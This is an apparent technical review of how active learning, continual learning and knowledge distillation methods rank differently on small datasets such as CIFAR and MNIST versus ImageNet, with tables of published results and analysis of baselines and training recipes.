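For each class, BASE selects the same number of images closest to the decision boundary, or ten per class with ImageNet's batches of 10,000. With last-layer training, it beat even the rule that used the hidden labels, so choosing images near a boundary must help beyond balancing the classes. With full fine-tuning, it only matched margin selection and BADGE.

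With a stronger pretrained network, BASE reached 81.2% top-1 accuracy using 71% of ImageNet's labels, the same accuracy as with all of them. Random selection reached 80.7% with the same number of labels, and still only 81.0% with 1.1 million, 200,000 more than BASE needed.

### A second test of class balance

In *A Simple Baseline for Low-Budget Active Learning*, Pourahmadi, Nooralinejad and Pirsiavash (2021) also trained only the last layer on top of self-supervised features, on both CIFAR and ImageNet. They included a selection rule that uses hidden labels to pick the same number of images from every class. Their own method, K-means, groups the pool into one cluster for each image to be labeled and picks the image nearest each cluster's center. The table gives accuracy in percent.

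| Selection rule | CIFAR-10, 300 labels | CIFAR-100, 1,000 labels | ImageNet, 7,000 labels | ImageNet, 192,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.6 | 24.6 | 39.2 | 57.9 |
| Equal per class (uses hidden labels) | 51.9 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 57.9 |
| Entropy | 47.7 | 20.8 | 25.6 | 54.3 |
| Coreset | 46.5 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 56.6 |
| VAAL | 47.7 | 24.1 | 34.9 | 57.4 |
| K-means | 52.1 | 27.1 | 42.6 | 58.0 |

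Here the small datasets weren't misleading. Entropy, coreset and VAAL lose to random selection in every column, and K-means wins in every column. (The CIFAR results aren't fully independent of ImageNet, because the network had learned its features from ImageNet's images.)

The study also casts doubt on the size of the balance effect. With 1,000 ImageNet labels, picking equally from every class gained 3.4 points over random selection, which misses more than a third of the classes at that size. With 26,000 labels, the gain was 0.2 points. Emam and colleagues started with more than 26,000 labels and still found a gain of 6 points, even though their rule had balanced only 10,000 of the 40,000 labels after one round. The two teams used different networks, pretraining methods and optimizers, and part of the 6-point gain probably comes from how Emam and colleagues trained the last layer.

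Missing classes don't fully explain the failures either. With 3,000 labels, entropy selection covered 84% of ImageNet's classes and random selection covered 95%. With 13,000 labels, both covered every class, but entropy selection was still 11 points behind. It may have picked very uneven numbers of images per class, or images too unusual to learn much from.

So class structure seems a better explanation than the sheer number of images, but only under some conditions. The images and classes of ImageNet were the same whether Emam and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network or only the last layer, and the verdict on the selection rules changed. (Balance is also a concern for methods that prune a labeled training set.)

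### Gains that were already fragile on CIFAR

Two earlier re-tests suggest instead that many rules never had a reliable advantage. *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (Mittal, Tatarchenko et al., 2019) compared several rules on CIFAR-10, going from 5,000 to 20,000 labels. The best, learning loss, trains an extra module to predict the size of the network's error on each image. Without data augmentation, it beat random selection by 3.2 points. With modern augmentation, every rule improved greatly and they ended within 0.4 points of each other. On CIFAR-100, augmentation also made a 1.4-point lead insignificant and changed the order of the rules.

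Mittal and colleagues also tried semi-supervised training, in which the network learns from the unlabeled images as well as the labeled ones. With labels for 5,000 randomly chosen images, it did almost as well as the selection rules did with 20,000 labels and ordinary training. Combining it with learning loss added 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the combination had trouble matching random selection. With only a few hundred labels per round, no rule consistently beat random selection on either dataset. They suspect that a chosen batch no longer resembles the data as a whole, and that this harm outweighs the benefit of the "interesting" images.

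Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, measured how much results vary by chance. On each CIFAR dataset, they drew five random starting sets and trained five times from each, making 25 runs per selection rule. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1 to 2.5 points, as large as many published gains, and no rule differed significantly from random selection in a statistical test.

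The baselines in earlier papers were also weak. With 20% of CIFAR-10's labels, published accuracies for VAAL and coreset were both about 68%. Random selection reached 77.3% in the new experiments, and 86.2% once the team added stronger regularization (more data augmentation, and averaging the network's weights over several points in training). Even the choice of optimizer could change which method did better. With a ResNet-18 trained on 20% of the labels using Adam, accuracy was 1.6 points higher with VAAL's images than with random ones. With plain stochastic gradient descent, it was 0.5 points lower with VAAL's images, and both accuracies were higher than with Adam.

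Munjal and colleagues then ran VAAL and coreset on ImageNet, without self-supervised pretraining. With 25% of the labels, VAAL beat random selection by 0.03 points and coreset trailed it by 0.57. With stronger regularization, VAAL beat it by 0.37 points and coreset by 0.44. These are single runs, so the differences could easily be luck. Still, they give no sign that ImageNet is a harsher test than CIFAR, where the same methods had gained nothing over random selection under similar training.

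According to Gashi, Deng and Elezi (2024), in *Deep Active Learning*, VAAL's official code mistakenly reports accuracy on the training set. In their own tests, VAAL didn't outperform random selection.

Some gains on small datasets are real, however. Gashi and colleagues ran five trials per rule and found that entropy selection beat random selection by about 3 points for most of the CIFAR-10 experiment. It also finished more than 4 points ahead on Caltech-256, a dataset of about 30,000 higher-resolution photographs, but on CIFAR-100 it took 12 rounds to pull clearly ahead. Learning loss beat random selection by nearly as much as entropy did on CIFAR-10, yet finished almost 1 point behind random selection on Caltech-256. The number of images can't explain this reversal, because Caltech-256 has fewer images than CIFAR-10, though it has over 25 times as many classes.

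### Thirteen rules on five small datasets

*An Empirical Study on the Efficacy of Deep Active Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is the widest comparison of selection rules on small data. It covers MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and a set of traffic signs. The table shows how many points each rule gained over random selection, averaged over all rounds. CoreGCN is a variant of coreset that uses an extra network to compute the features.

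| Selection rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1.40 | 1.95 | 2.21 | 0.17 |
| BADGE | 1.84 | 1.89 | 1.72 | – |
| Coreset | −1.15 | 0.95 | 2.07 | 0.57 |
| CoreGCN | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.35 | −5.19 |
| VAAL | −0.34 | −0.49 | −2.01 | −0.32 |
| Learning loss | −2.32 | −2.38 | −1.31 | 0.05 |

On CIFAR-10, Mittal and colleagues found learning loss to be the best rule (without augmentation), Gashi and colleagues found it second best, and Li and colleagues found it the worst. Because these studies disagree so much about a single dataset, a different result on ImageNet needs no special explanation.

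Ten of the thirteen rules have results on all the datasets. The rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is 0.93, so having ten times as many classes barely changed the order. The correlation falls to 0.31 between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and to −0.43 between MNIST and Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet has only twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 and the same number of images in each, so the number of classes is unlikely to explain the change. Its images also come from a different source and have four times as many pixels. With only ten rules, and several gaps of less than half a point, chance must also play a part.

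Semi-supervised training again mattered more than selection. On Tiny ImageNet, it gained 7.56 points with random selection and 7.68 with the best selection rule. The best rule therefore added about 0.1 points, compared with about 1.3 on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on MNIST. In this respect, the small datasets made active selection look more useful than it was on the larger one.

### Active learning with large pretrained models

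Results with newer models are more favorable to active learning. *LabelBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined semi-supervised training with CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned web images. With 400,000 ImageNet labels and full fine-tuning, random selection reached 76.1% accuracy. Least confidence and margin selection both reached 77.4%, BADGE reached 77.2%, and coreset reached 75.5%. Each figure averages only two trials, but the gaps are several times the standard errors.

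Zhang and colleagues also used a frozen network with a simple last layer to choose the images, then fine-tuned the whole network on them. Least confidence still reached 77.2%. A frozen network can evidently choose useful images, so the failures Emam and colleagues saw with last-layer training may come more from learning from the chosen images than from choosing them.

Active learning saved a larger share of the labels on CIFAR-10, where it needed less than a quarter of them to match random selection. On ImageNet it saved up to half, even though the goal was easier. The aim there was only to label the pool itself, with people labeling the difficult images and the model labeling the rest.

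The labeling budget complicates any such comparison. Labeling 10% of the data means 500 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only about 128 on ImageNet, and rules that pick the images a model is least certain about tend to do badly when labels are scarce. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) started with 100 labels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and added 20 at a time, using a pretrained ResNet-18. The losses from picking uncertain images often outweighed the gains. In *MedCAL-Bench* (2025), which applies pretrained models to medical images, the ranking of some rules changes as the budget grows from 2% to 10% of the data. Simple rules remain competitive, however. *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (2026) compared picking images on which the model had low confidence, high confidence or a mixture of the two, and low confidence worked best across several datasets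 and networks.

*BoSS* (Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much selection could improve. In each round, ten selection rules propose ten batches each. The program trains a last layer with each of the 100 batches, using the hidden labels, and keeps the batch that gives the highest test accuracy. Nobody could do this in practice, but it sets a target for existing rules. The team ran it on ten datasets with frozen pretrained networks and averaged the results over ten trials.

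On CIFAR-10, the existing rules came fairly close to this ideal selector. On ImageNet, with the DINOv2 network, the ideal selector's gain over random selection was about twice that of the best existing rule. The gap was also large on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Food-101 (photographs of 101 kinds of food). CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 mainly in its classes, so the wider gap there probably comes from having more classes or finer distinctions between them.

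In the early rounds, especially on datasets with many classes, the winning batches came mostly from two rules that use the hidden labels to make each cluster correspond to one class. This fits Pourahmadi and colleagues' finding that covering every class matters most when labels are few. Huseljic and colleagues warn that part of the gap comes from information that no real selection rule could have, and they don't know how large that part is.

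## Re-tests of continual learning

In continual learning, a network learns one task, loses access to most or all of that task's data, and then learns the next. A hospital, for instance, might have to delete old patient records but still want to update its diagnostic software. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task changes weights that the old task depended on, and accuracy on the old task collapses. Training on data from both tasks together prevents this, but requires the old data.

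### The usual tests

Researchers usually build the sequence of tasks from a small dataset. Permuted MNIST creates each new task by choosing a random shuffle of the pixels and applying it to every image. Each task is therefore as hard as the original but needs a different solution. Split MNIST divides the digits into five tasks: 0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on up to 8 or 9. Split CIFAR-100 usually has ten tasks of ten classes each.

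Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, sorted continual learning tests into three settings. On Split MNIST, the task-incremental setting gives the network the task number along with each test image, so for an image from the third task it only has to choose between 4 and 5. In the domain-incremental setting, the network doesn't get the task number, but it only has to classify the digit as the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd. In the class-incremental setting, it gets no task number and must choose among all ten digits.

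Networks in the task-incremental setting typically have a separate output layer, or "head", for each task. This is the least realistic setting, because anyone who always knew the task could train a separate network for each and avoid forgetting altogether.

### Elastic weight consolidation and replay

One of the best-known methods is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. A large network has many combinations of weights that solve a task about equally well, so there is probably a good solution for task B close to the one it found for task A. EWC looks for it by minimizing

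L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,i)².

Here θ is the set of weights, and L_B is the ordinary training loss on task B. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,i is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ measures how much weight i matters to task A, and λ sets the importance of remembering A relative to learning B. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on weights that matter more to A. If λ = 1 and two weights each move by 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for a weight with F = 100 but only 0.005 for one with F = 1.

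EWC computes Fᵢ by differentiating the network's log-probability for an example's label with respect to weight i, squaring the result, and averaging over examples from task A. These averages form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. The penalty is based on Bayes' rule, under which a probability distribution over the weights contains all the information about them from task A. That distribution is too complicated to compute, so EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centered on the old weights and treats the weights as independent. The approximation is accurate only near the old weights, and a long series of tasks may move the network far from them.

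Replay avoids this approximation by keeping some old examples and mixing them into each new batch. It minimizes L_B(θ) + L_M(θ), where L_M is the loss on the stored examples M. Storing examples takes memory, and privacy rules may forbid it.

EWC learned a long sequence of permuted MNIST tasks with only a modest rise in errors, and it helped a single network learn several Atari games in turn. Kirkpatrick and colleagues called the method "scalable and effective". Researchers still use tests like permuted MNIST. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the original paper's title and confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting on permuted and rotated MNIST.

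### EWC fails on MNIST without task numbers

Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, argued that these tests were too easy because of their design, not the dataset. They proposed five requirements: later tasks should resemble earlier ones, all tasks should share one output layer, the network shouldn't be given the task number during testing, it shouldn't retrain freely on old tasks, and there should be more than two tasks. The class-incremental version of Split MNIST meets all five.

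On that test, EWC forgot every task except the most recent one. So did variational continual learning, a related method that keeps a probability distribution for every weight. Farquhar and Gal's own method, which trains an image generator on each task and replays the generated digits, reached about 96% accuracy. When the network had a separate head for each task, every method did well. Both tests used the same images, so the dataset can't have caused the difference. Replacing MNIST with Fashion-MNIST lowered accuracy but left the ranking unchanged.

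Most of these networks could still tell a 0 from a 1 long after learning the first task. They lost the ability to tell a 1 from a 7, which they had seen more recently, and a test that gives them the task number doesn't measure that ability.

Permuted MNIST is also too easy because newly scrambled digits produce smaller updates to the network than new ordinary digits do. When a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 first sees a 7, it confidently gives a wrong answer. The gradient for each output is pₖ − yₖ, the predicted probability minus the correct value (1 for the right class and 0 for the others), so a confident mistake produces a large update. The penalty doesn't grow to match, so the update overwhelms it. Scrambled digits look like nothing the network has seen, so its predictions are less confident. Farquhar and Gal measured an average prediction entropy of 0.453 on newly permuted digits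 and 0.003 on newly introduced ordinary ones. They also tried multiplying the penalty by 10, 100 and 1,000 in variational continual learning, but this didn't help significantly.

Hsu and colleagues tuned the baselines more carefully. Their replay method kept about 1,100 randomly chosen images, which take up as much memory as the extra numbers that a memory-saving version of EWC stores. The table shows average accuracy in percent on Split MNIST.

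| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, Adam optimizer | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 |
| Plain training, Adagrad optimizer | 98.1 | 58.1 | 19.8 |
| Equal penalty on every weight | 98.2 | 66.0 | 22.5 |
| EWC | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| Replay of generated images | 99.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 |
| Simple replay | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| Training on all tasks at once | 99.5 | 98.6 | 97.5 |

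A network that can classify only the last two digits scores about 20% in the class-incremental setting, so EWC, at 19.8%, retained essentially nothing of the earlier digits. Simple replay nearly matched replay of generated images. Storing the images in a more compact format made room for about 4,400 in the same memory and raised accuracy to 95.6%, higher than every more complicated method in the comparison.

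The choice of baseline also matters in the task-incremental column. EWC beats plain training with Adam by 4.2 points, but switching the optimizer from Adam to Adagrad gains 4.6 points without any method to prevent forgetting.

A small change in the test setup can matter even more. In class-incremental permuted MNIST, each digit counts as a new class under each permutation, for 100 classes in all. EWC reached 26.3% when the network added outputs as new classes arrived, and 92.0% when it had all 100 outputs from the start. On Split MNIST, the same change made no difference to EWC.

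EWC can still help when λ is well chosen. Hsu and colleagues also ran a task-incremental sequence of 78 two-class tasks from five small datasets. The memory-saving version of EWC finished at 82.1% with the best λ, against 77.9% for Adagrad and 58.1% for Adam. With the worst λ it finished at 61.1%, and in a convolutional network the worst λ did worse than plain Adam.

### A baseline that retrains from scratch

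Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020), in *GDumb*, tested an even simpler approach. GDumb stores a limited number of examples, balanced across classes. When the memory is full and a new class arrives, it deletes random examples from the largest class. To make predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on only the stored examples. Prabhu and colleagues ran it under ten sets of rules from earlier papers, mostly on MNIST and CIFAR but also on Tiny ImageNet and a 100-class part of ImageNet. It matched or beat the best published accuracy in almost all of them, although it never carries a trained network from one task to the next.

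*Rehearsal revealed* (2021) objects that GDumb is hardly a continual learner and describes it as reducing the problem to choosing which samples to keep. That is a fair objection to GDumb as a practical method, but it makes the result more worrying for the benchmarks, because a good score on them evidently doesn't require continual learning.

GDumb also benefits when the rules don't limit computing time. In Prabhu and colleagues' supplementary experiments with a stronger network and 500 stored CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose from 28.4% after 8 passes through them to 47.5% after 512. On MNIST, with 250 stored images, 8 passes were enough to reach 91.7% accuracy.

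### The same methods on more classes

The failures so far happened on MNIST, so a larger dataset wasn't needed to expose them. Researchers have to run the same methods on several datasets to find out whether small datasets also give the wrong ranking.

*Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kemker, McClure and colleagues, 2017) re-tested continual learning methods on MNIST, images of 200 bird species and 100 classes of sounds. Networks were trained on half of each dataset's classes, and the rest were then added one at a time. The score is the average accuracy on all classes seen so far, divided by the accuracy of a network trained on everything at once. EWC scored 0.133 on MNIST, below the 0.181 of a plain network, and only 0.094 on the birds and 0.034 on the sounds. GeppNet, which stores and replays all earlier data, scored 0.922 on MNIST, 0.585 on the birds and 0.947 on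 the sounds.

Kemker and colleagues urged researchers to use larger datasets, but both of their harder datasets have fewer training examples than MNIST (about 6,000 bird images and 29,000 sounds). The extra difficulty must therefore come from something else, such as the number of classes or the few examples in each. The five methods in this test also ranked in the same order on MNIST and the sounds, and in nearly the same order on the birds (a rank correlation of 0.8).

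Their permutation test gave less consistent results. EWC scored higher than the plain network on MNIST (0.746 to 0.702) and by a wider margin on the bird dataset, but it scored lower on the sound dataset (0.251 to 0.446).

*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) makes a harsher comparison, taking most of its results from an earlier benchmark by Zając and colleagues. Classes arrive one at a time, and the network receives each new image only once. Replay methods can store 500 images. MiniImageNet is a 100-class sample of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent.

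| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10.1 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DER++ | 91.9 | 35.6 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DER | 91.7 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDumb | 91.0 | 50.7 | 8.2 | – |
| Simple replay | 84.4 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| iCaRL | 83.1 | 37.8 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| X-DER | 83.0 | 43.2 | 15.6 | 8.2 |
| Random features | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| One pass over all classes, shuffled | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

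EWC scores at or near the level of random guessing on all four datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet). For replay methods, MNIST results poorly predict results on the other three. DER++, which also trains the network to reproduce its own earlier outputs, scores 7.5 points higher than simple replay on MNIST but 4 to 6 points lower on the others. Across the eight replay methods with results on all four datasets, scores on miniImageNet have a rank correlation of about −0.4 with scores on MNIST, 0.5 with CIFAR-10 and 0.75 with CIFAR-100.

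The number of classes can't explain all of this, because the methods already rank differently on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which both have ten classes, images of nearly the same size and 50 stored images per class. That difference must come from the content of the images or from the networks, since researchers usually use a much simpler network on MNIST. CIFAR-100 has more classes than CIFAR-10, but the memory also holds only 5 images per class instead of 50. Having fewer stored images per class probably explains why GDumb, which learns only from its memory, beats simple replay by 10 points on CIFAR-10 but loses to it by 4 on CIFAR-100.

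The results of the random-features method cast doubt on the whole test. The method transforms the pixels with a fixed set of random functions, averages the results for each class, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average by Mahalanobis distance. It stores no images and never trains a deep network, yet it beats every other continual learning method in the table. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that such benchmarks may be too restrictive for a network to learn good features. Even with all classes shuffled together, a network trained in a single pass reaches only 74.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

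### Continual learning on ImageNet

In *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2019), Hayes, Kafle and colleagues tested several replay methods on the full ImageNet. The networks were first trained on 100 classes. They were then trained on the other 900 in groups of 100, one image at a time and in a single pass. The team's own method, REMIND, freezes the early layers and stores compressed features instead of images, so it can keep about 960,000 examples in the memory that 10,000 uncompressed images would need.

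The team ran the same methods on CORe50, a set of video frames showing ten types of object. A score of 1 means the method matched a network trained on all the data at once. SLDA keeps the network frozen and classifies images by their distance to class averages. BiC and Unified both extend iCaRL.

| Method | ImageNet | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.288 | 0.334 |
| iCaRL | 0.306 | 0.690 |
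| BiC | 0.440 | 0.410 |
| Unified | 0.614 | 0.510 |
| SLDA | 0.752 | 0.958 |
| REMIND | 0.855 | 0.978 |

REMIND and SLDA lead on both datasets, but iCaRL is well ahead of BiC and Unified on CORe50 and well behind them on ImageNet. Someone choosing among those three by their CORe50 results would have picked the worst one for ImageNet. However, the tests differed in more than dataset size. The CORe50 networks started with weights trained on the whole of ImageNet, and the replay methods could store 5 images per class instead of 10. The CORe50 scores are also top-1 accuracy, while the ImageNet scores are top-5.

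The single-pass rule explains some of the low ImageNet scores. BiC, iCaRL and Unified are designed to go through each group of classes many times. When Hayes and colleagues allowed this, the methods did much better on ImageNet, and the best of them slightly outperformed the single-pass version of REMIND. The best method's accuracy fell by more than 19% under the single-pass rule.

They didn't run EWC on ImageNet, but on CORe50 it repeated its behavior on MNIST, scoring 0.893 with task numbers and 0.413 without them.

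### A fixed computing budget

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, argued that most research limits storage when it should limit computation. They calculated that storing one large continual learning dataset in the cloud costs at most 6 cents a month, while training on it once costs about $100. In their experiments, every method could keep all the old data but had a limited amount of training. Their ImageNet2K stream starts with a network trained on ImageNet and adds another 1,000 classes and 1.2 million images over 20 steps. Each step allows 400 updates of 1,500 images, enough to cover a quarter to a half of the stored data.

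The baseline trains on a random selection of old and new images with equal numbers from each class. No published technique consistently beat it. One group of techniques uses distillation, which trains the network to reproduce the outputs of an earlier version of itself. The best distillation methods averaged 54.9% when images of the new classes arrived in random order, against 55.9% for the baseline, and 64.0% against 64.9% when the classes arrived in turn. On a stream of landmark photographs, the gap was much larger, at 26.4% against 35.7%.

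The compute budget explains much of this. Distillation runs an extra network on every image, so it got only two-thirds as many updates as the baseline. On the landmarks dataset, it finished 11.4 points behind when the baseline had 40 updates per step, and 3.9 points behind when the baseline had 400. The dataset was the same in both cases, so its size can't explain the change.

Corrections to the last layer, which add almost no computation, also failed to beat the baseline consistently. But techniques such as BiC correct the bias that arises when a network sees many new examples and few old ones, and there is much less of this bias when all the old data is available and every class is sampled equally.

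For EWC, the main problem is the design of the test. Its accuracy on Split MNIST drops from 97.7% to 19.8% just because the network has to choose among all ten digits without a task number. That failure is so complete that testing on larger datasets adds little. For replay methods, the choice of dataset matters. Rankings on MNIST are nearly worthless, while those on CIFAR carry over moderately well to miniImageNet. Results on full ImageNet depend heavily on limits on passes through the data and computing time. Without matching CIFAR experiments under the same limits, they can't show how much of the difficulty comes from scale.

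### Pretrained models

Large pretrained models make some of these methods look unnecessary. In *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022) froze a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They stored only the average feature vector of each class and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. Learning a new class doesn't change the old averages, so the method can lose accuracy on old classes only by confusing them with similar new ones.

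This method reached 83.7% on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100. L2P, which learns small extra inputs that adapt the same transformer to each image, reached 83.8%, and EWC reached 47.0%. When Janson and colleagues trained an ordinary last layer on the same frozen features, accuracy was only 17.7%. Because the features were fixed, all of that forgetting took place in the last layer.

The simple method and L2P score about the same on Split CIFAR-100, but their results differ on other datasets. L2P led 61.6% to 55.6% on ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes of images such as cartoons, graffiti and origami, while the simple method led 83.2% to 78.3% on CORe50.

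Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues found something similar in 2024, when they replaced their random features with those of a pretrained transformer and added classes one at a time. On CIFAR-100, their simple classifier tied at 86.8% with SLCA, which continues to fine-tune the whole transformer. It beat SLCA by 64.9% to 54.2% on ImageNet-R and by 67.1% to 18.2% on photographs of car models. Janson and colleagues suggest that pretraining may already have captured most of what the usual benchmarks contain, and they recommend testing on images that differ more from the pretraining data. CIFAR-100 also leaves little room for improvement. Training on all its classes at once gives 93.8%, only 7 points above the simple classifier, whereas the gap is nearly 29 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

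## Re-tests of knowledge distillation

Knowledge distillation usually trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger and more accurate one, the teacher, so that the student can run on a phone or in a car. Researchers have proposed many refinements of the original method and tested most of them on CIFAR-100. In *VanillaKD*, Hao, Guo and colleagues (2023) found that the refinements' advantage nearly disappeared on ImageNet. They also varied the training recipe on both datasets, which helps separate the effect of the recipe from that of the data.

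### Soft labels and temperature

An ordinary hard label gives the correct class and nothing else. A trained network also gives a probability to every wrong class, and these probabilities contain useful information. In an example from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a picture of a BMW has very little chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. Their method trains the student on the teacher's probabilities, called soft labels. (Soft labels also matter a great deal in dataset distillation.)

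A confident teacher gives the wrong classes such tiny probabilities that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax, as ODIN does. Suppose the teacher's logits are 10 for "car", 6 for "truck" and 2 for "carrot". At T = 1 the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At T = 4 they are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student has much more to learn from the wrong answers. A common form of the full loss is

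L = α · CE(y, p) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(q_T ‖ p_T).

CE is the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives the correct class y. The second term compares the teacher's softened probabilities, q_T, with the student's, p_T, using KL(q ‖ p) = Σ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ), which is zero only when the two match. Softening shrinks the gradients by a factor of about T², and the T² in the loss compensates for this.

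On MNIST, a small network made 146 test errors with ordinary training and 74 when trained with soft labels from a teacher network, which made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against 3s, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

### Early re-tests

The original method at first seemed to fail on ImageNet. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) trained a ResNet-18 without a teacher and got an error rate of 30.24%. With a ResNet-18, ResNet-34 or ResNet-50 as the teacher, the error rose to 30.57%, 30.79% and 30.95%. But when they switched off the distillation term partway through training, the error fell to between 29.01% and 29.35%, lower than without a teacher. They suspect that the student was too small to fit both the labels and the teacher, and fit the teacher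 at the expense of the labels. Their CIFAR-10 results did predict one of their ImageNet findings, that larger and more accurate teachers don't necessarily produce better students.

Ruffy and Chahal (2019), in *The State Of Knowledge Distillation For Classification Tasks*, found that some refinements of knowledge distillation failed even on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, the original method reached 90.3% and ordinary training 89.4%, while two methods that match the networks' internal features reached only 87.1% and 87.5%. CIFAR-100 led to the same conclusion. Ruffy and Chahal couldn't explain the feature methods' poor results, which may be due to mistakes in their own implementations. They also found a bug in PyTorch's calculation of the KL divergence term. Fixing it raised the original method's accuracy by about 1 point, so earlier papers may have compared their methods with a baseline weakened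 by the bug.

### Refining the loss or matching features

Later methods mostly either change the loss on the outputs or match features inside the networks. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, took the first approach. They showed that, for an image whose correct class has teacher probability q_y, the original KL term splits into

KL = (mismatch on the correct class versus all others) + (1 − q_y) × (mismatch among the wrong classes).

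Standard distillation weights the part of the loss about the wrong classes by 1 − q_y, where q_y is the probability the teacher gives the correct class. If the teacher is 99% sure of the correct class, that weight is only 0.01. Decoupled Knowledge Distillation (DKD) replaces it with a constant, β. On one CIFAR-100 teacher-student pair, using a constant raised accuracy from 73.63% to 74.79%, and increasing β to 8 raised it to 76.32%.

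*Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher* (Huang, You and colleagues, 2022) introduces DIST, which replaces KL divergence with 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. One term measures the correlation across classes for each image, and another measures it across the images in a batch for each class. The student can be less confident than the teacher without any penalty, as long as its probabilities rise and fall in proportion to the teacher's.

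*Distilling Knowledge via Knowledge Review* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced ReviewKD, which trains the student to match the teacher's features. Earlier methods paired each student layer with the teacher layer at the same level, but ReviewKD lets one student layer learn from several teacher layers. CRD (contrastive representation distillation) pulls the student's features for an image toward the teacher's features for the same image and away from those of other images. On ImageNet, it has to store features for every training image.

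### The small data pitfall

Hao and colleagues compared the original method with two rivals, DKD and DIST, under an older training recipe, for which they used published results, and under a stronger one. On ImageNet, the stronger recipe used the AdamW optimizer and 300 epochs (passes through the training images) instead of 90. On CIFAR-100, it used more data augmentation and 2,400 epochs instead of 240. The deficit is the number of points by which the original method trails the better rival.

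| Dataset | Teacher and student | Original, older recipe | Deficit | Original, stronger recipe | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 70.66% | 1.41 | 73.46% | 0.06 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | 68.58% | 4.66 | 74.23% | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56, ResNet-20 | 70.66% | 1.31 | 72.34% | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32×4, ResNet-8×4 | 73.33% | 2.99 | 75.90% | 2.25 |

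With the older recipe, the original method's deficit was no smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, so a larger dataset alone didn't reduce it. The stronger recipe barely changed the average deficit on CIFAR-100, where it grew by 0.86 points in one pair and shrank by 0.74 in the other. On ImageNet, the same recipe reduced the deficit by 1.35 and 4.63 points, or 2.99 on average. Hao and colleagues use the term "small data pitfall" for underestimating the original method because of results on small datasets.

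Part of that difference comes from a weak baseline. The 68.58% in the table is lower than the 68.87% that the same student reached without a teacher. When Zhao and colleagues ran the original method themselves, they got 71.03% and 70.50% for the two ImageNet pairs. (They call the second student MobileNet-V1, not V2.) These figures reduce the older deficits to 1.04 and 2.74, and the 3-point difference to about 1.9. The pattern remains, but almost 2 points of the fall from 4.66 to 0.03 come from the weak baseline.

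The comparison also can't show which property of ImageNet matters, because the number of classes, the number of images, the resolution and the networks all changed at once. The "stronger recipe" also differed between the two datasets, since the CIFAR-100 version kept the old optimizer. In the first ImageNet pair, all three students finished close to their teacher's accuracy of 73.31%, which may have reduced the differences between methods.

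### Fewer images, same classes

Hao and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on 30% and 60% of ImageNet, keeping all 1,000 classes and the same total number of training steps. With 30% of the images, DKD led the original method by 0.28 points and DIST led it by 0.17. With 60%, the leads were 0.14 and 0.01. With the full dataset and the same teacher, DKD and DIST trailed the original method by 0.04 and 0.02 points. These last figures come from elsewhere in the paper, because its direct comparison with the subsets uses a larger teacher for the full dataset.

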